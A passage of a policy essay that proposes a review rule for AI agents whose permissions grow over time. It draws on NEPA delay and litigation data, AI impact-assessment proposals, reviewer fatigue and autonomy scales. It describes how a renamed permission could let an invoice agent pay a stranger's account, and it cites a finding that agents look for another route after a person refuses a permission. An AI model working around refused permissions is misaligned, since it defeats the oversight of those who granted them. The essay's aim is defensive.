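Critics usually object that a review rule will be slow and expensive. They can point to full environmental impact statements in the United States, which were slow almost from the start. In the 1970s, GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, found that a sample of 29 took 31 months on average. The median was 3.6 years for those finished in 2019, and later fell to 2.2 years. The Council on Environmental Quality prefers the median to the average because a few statements take extremely long, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years. Its figures include pauses unrelated to the review, such as a loss of funding.

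Nobody knows the total cost. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) found that agencies didn't routinely track it. The only government-wide estimate, made by a task force in 2003, was $250,000 to $2 million for a typical full statement. The same task force estimated $5,000 to $200,000 for a short assessment, according to House Natural Resources Committee Democrats. At the Department of Energy, the median payment to contractors for a full statement was $1.4 million between 2003 and 2012. The average was $6.6 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal agencies can’t track costs or benefits of National Environmental Policy Act*, because a few statements were very expensive, including one that cost $85 million.

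The council estimated, according to GAO, that less than 1 per cent of reviews are full statements and about 95 per cent use a categorical exclusion, which exempts a type of action that normally has no significant effect. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that exclusions covered 91 per cent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews. Agencies usually complete an exclusion in days or weeks.

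Lawsuits add to the delay, and the two sides disagree most about them. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases, in which the median project spent 19 months in court. Only 26 per cent of rulings required the agency to correct a flaw. Its main example is a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013 and lost in 2019. A huge fire burned the whole area the following year, before the work had properly begun. The institute accepts that nobody can tell how much difference the thinning would have made.

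Eric Biber replied in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that the study includes only projects challenged in court, so it can't show how often NEPA delays projects in general. A low success rate also doesn't prove that the lawsuits were frivolous. The threat of a lawsuit may have improved projects that nobody sued over, and those projects aren't in the data.

Some figures in this dispute also change meaning as people repeat them. Thomas and colleagues, who argue for faster reviews, write that litigation delays challenged projects by an average of 4.2 additional years. The figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which measured the time from a review's publication to the end of the appeal. A project can go ahead during some of that time, so the figure does not measure added delay.

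The act's defenders have a stronger case on how common the delays are. Ruple and Race found in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* that only one in 450 decisions led to a lawsuit, and that statements which took longer to prepare were less likely to face one. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* draws on more than 40 studies and reports. One found that factors outside the review caused 68 to 84 per cent of delays, depending on the agency. Another, on the Forest Service, found that reviews took up about a fifth of the planned time from proposal to completion.

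The average of one in 450 understates the risk to large projects, however. Full statements are about 1 per cent of reviews but account for 37 per cent of the district court rulings in the Breakthrough Institute's data. If lawsuits follow the same pattern, roughly one full statement in 12 ends up in court. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different years and count different things. It suggests that both sides are partly right, since most projects pass quickly while some of the largest wait for years. Neither side has measured how much harm the reviews prevented. GAO found that information on the benefits was mostly qualitative, so the figures can't show whether the reviews were worth their cost.

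A company could adopt NEPA's method of sorting without the lawsuits. Four of the invoice agent's seven changes would get a full review, a far higher share than under NEPA, but this agent handles money and the example deliberately uses problematic changes. An agent that summarises meetings might change 20 times without triggering a full review. If half the changes across all the company's agents needed one, the limits would be too tight.

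Planning ahead may also save time. Zapatka and Landau found that full statements building on an earlier programme review took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples were small, and the 593 days exclude the programme review itself. Short assessments that built on a programme review took longer than ordinary short ones (734 days compared with 421), so the gain comes mainly when an agency avoids or shortens a full statement.

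### Proposals to assess the impact of AI

The idea of borrowing from environmental law dates back to at least 2018. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for documenting AI services, credits the law scholar Andrew Selbst with suggesting an "algorithmic impact statement" modeled on the environmental impact statement. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out a process in which a government agency would review a system before acquiring it, tell the public about it, take comments, allow a period for challenges and later renew the assessment. By 2021 there were 38 methods of AI impact assessment, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024).

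A rule for growing agents would mainly add a way to decide when the next assessment is due. It would not fix the problems critics have found in the assessments themselves.

Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that only the people who build a system have the information needed to assess it. He says they will inevitably have some discretion, and the law depends on their willing cooperation. He suggests that regulators identify the natural "pause points" in development and ask for information at those points. For the invoice agent, a request for a new permission is an obvious pause point, because someone already has to act on it.

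Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, which compares impact assessments in several fields, warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical measures. The illustrative rule relies on both. The company reviews itself and counts euros and hours because they are easy to count. Neither figure would include the harm to a supplier who goes bankrupt because a payment went to a stranger.

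A witness quoted by openparliament.ca raised a different doubt, that a large share of the harms from algorithms may be impossible to foresee. A list of dangerous combinations doesn't help against those harms. The cap on daily payments still limits the loss from an unforeseen fraud, but it doesn't limit harms that don't involve money.

The sharpest criticism is in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, a newsletter essay about American state laws and bills against algorithmic discrimination. It describes a hypothetical dentist who asks an AI model to help with invoices and routine paperwork. Within a minute, the model has also designed a new office workflow and a pricing system that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 per cent. Because the changes could affect what different groups of patients pay, the dentist would probably have to write an impact assessment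 before using them. But the dentist can't describe a system's uses without having tried it. Once the assessment is written, the business would avoid small improvements, since each one could mean more paperwork.

According to the essay, an assessment does make some sense for a bank's model that scores loan applicants, which does one job, takes a long time to build and rarely changes.

This is a good argument against making a business predict everything it will do with a flexible tool, but a weaker one against a rule based on what the agent can reach and change. The dentist could let the model draft invoices for months without triggering a review, and gain the experience that the essay says is missing. The pricing system is different. One reader replied that it would be irresponsible to change a business this much without understanding the system, and that seems right whether or not a law requires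 an assessment.

The objection that the rule burdens small businesses is harder to answer. A dental practice has no fraud team to list dangerous combinations and no second manager to review the first. It would probably need its software supplier to provide the list and block those combinations by default.

### Reviewers who approve everything

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Four reviews in nine months is manageable, but one reviewer responsible for 100 such agents would face about 400, or two every working day. The company would have to keep the number of reviews low enough for people to do them properly.

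Agents can ask for approval less often without gaining more power. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that several tool calls may carry out one decision that a person has already approved, so the agent needn't ask again for each. If a clerk has approved paying a supplier, the agent can look up the supplier's account and send the money without further approval, but it needs separate approval to replace the account with a new one.

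The company's security staff could also test reviewers once a quarter by submitting a fake request that describes a listed combination in unfamiliar words. A reviewer who approved it would not be allowed to approve changes alone until someone had looked into why. This test is more informative than measuring how long reviews take, because a reviewer can leave a document open for an hour without reading it.

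A long report is also no proof of careful review. The Washington Examiner cites a Council on Environmental Quality warning that the extra work of making a statement "litigation-proof" may not improve it. For step 5, one page on who checks a new bank account would be more useful than 50 pages on the agent's accuracy.

The rule doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the reviewers understand the fraud and still approve step 5 to please the manager, the rule only provides a record of who approved it. So there should be a few outcomes that reviewers have no power to approve.

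### Larger requests and renamed permissions

A manager who expects four reviews may ask for all seven changes on the first day. That would be better in one respect, because reviewers would see the power to read outsiders' mail, change accounts and pay without approval in a single request. The fraud would be much easier to spot than when the permissions arrived months apart.

If a manager requested several permissions in one package, the company would lose the chance to learn between steps, and the request would probably include permissions that the agent didn't need. The reviewers could approve the package but activate its parts one at a time, each after its own test. Any part not activated within six months would lapse. The manager would then save time on reviews but gain nothing by requesting unneeded permissions.

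Managers can also exploit the categories. Zapatka and Landau warn that heavy use of categorical exclusions is not a success in itself, because agencies may use them to save time on actions that don't qualify. Counting exclusions doesn't establish whether each one was justified. A manager could similarly give an agent's new permission a harmless label. If refused permission for the agent to "edit supplier records", the manager might ask for permission to "add new suppliers" instead. The agent could then create a second record for an existing supplier, with a stranger's bank account in it, and pay that account.

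For this reason the rule refers to choosing which account receives money and doesn't mention editing records. The wording also matters when nobody is trying to evade the rule, because Salerno and colleagues note that agents tend to look for another way after a person refuses them a permission. An auditor could pick ten log entries each quarter and check in a test copy what the agent could do before and after each change. This would show whether an entry described as "data cleaning" had let the agent redirect a payment.

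### Measuring autonomy

An agent's autonomy is harder to express as a number than the money it can spend. The rule measures autonomy by the hours an agent runs with nobody present, which is a poor measure because a person can be present without paying attention.

A rough scale of autonomy may be enough to set a trigger for review. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents have three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. At "approve", it acts but needs a person's confirmation for riskier actions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", and the developers have not moved any kind of action to "autopilot". Agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because an agent that changed its own settings could alter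 its permissions.

The company could give each kind of action one of these levels and require a review whenever a kind of action moves to "autopilot". Nobody would have to decide whether an agent was 40 or 50 per cent autonomous. Under this version, step 2 would trigger a review in month 2, because small payments would no longer need the clerk's confirmation. The total would rise from four reviews to five, but the extra review seems worthwhile because it would catch the first payment that no person approves.

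The scale would still miss a clerk who confirms every draft without reading it. The company could address this by recording how the clerk approves payments in practice. If the clerk approves nearly every payment within a few seconds, or approves a false invoice that the finance staff planted, the register should list those payments as "autopilot" even though the software still requires confirmation. That entry would trigger a review, although nobody had changed the agent.
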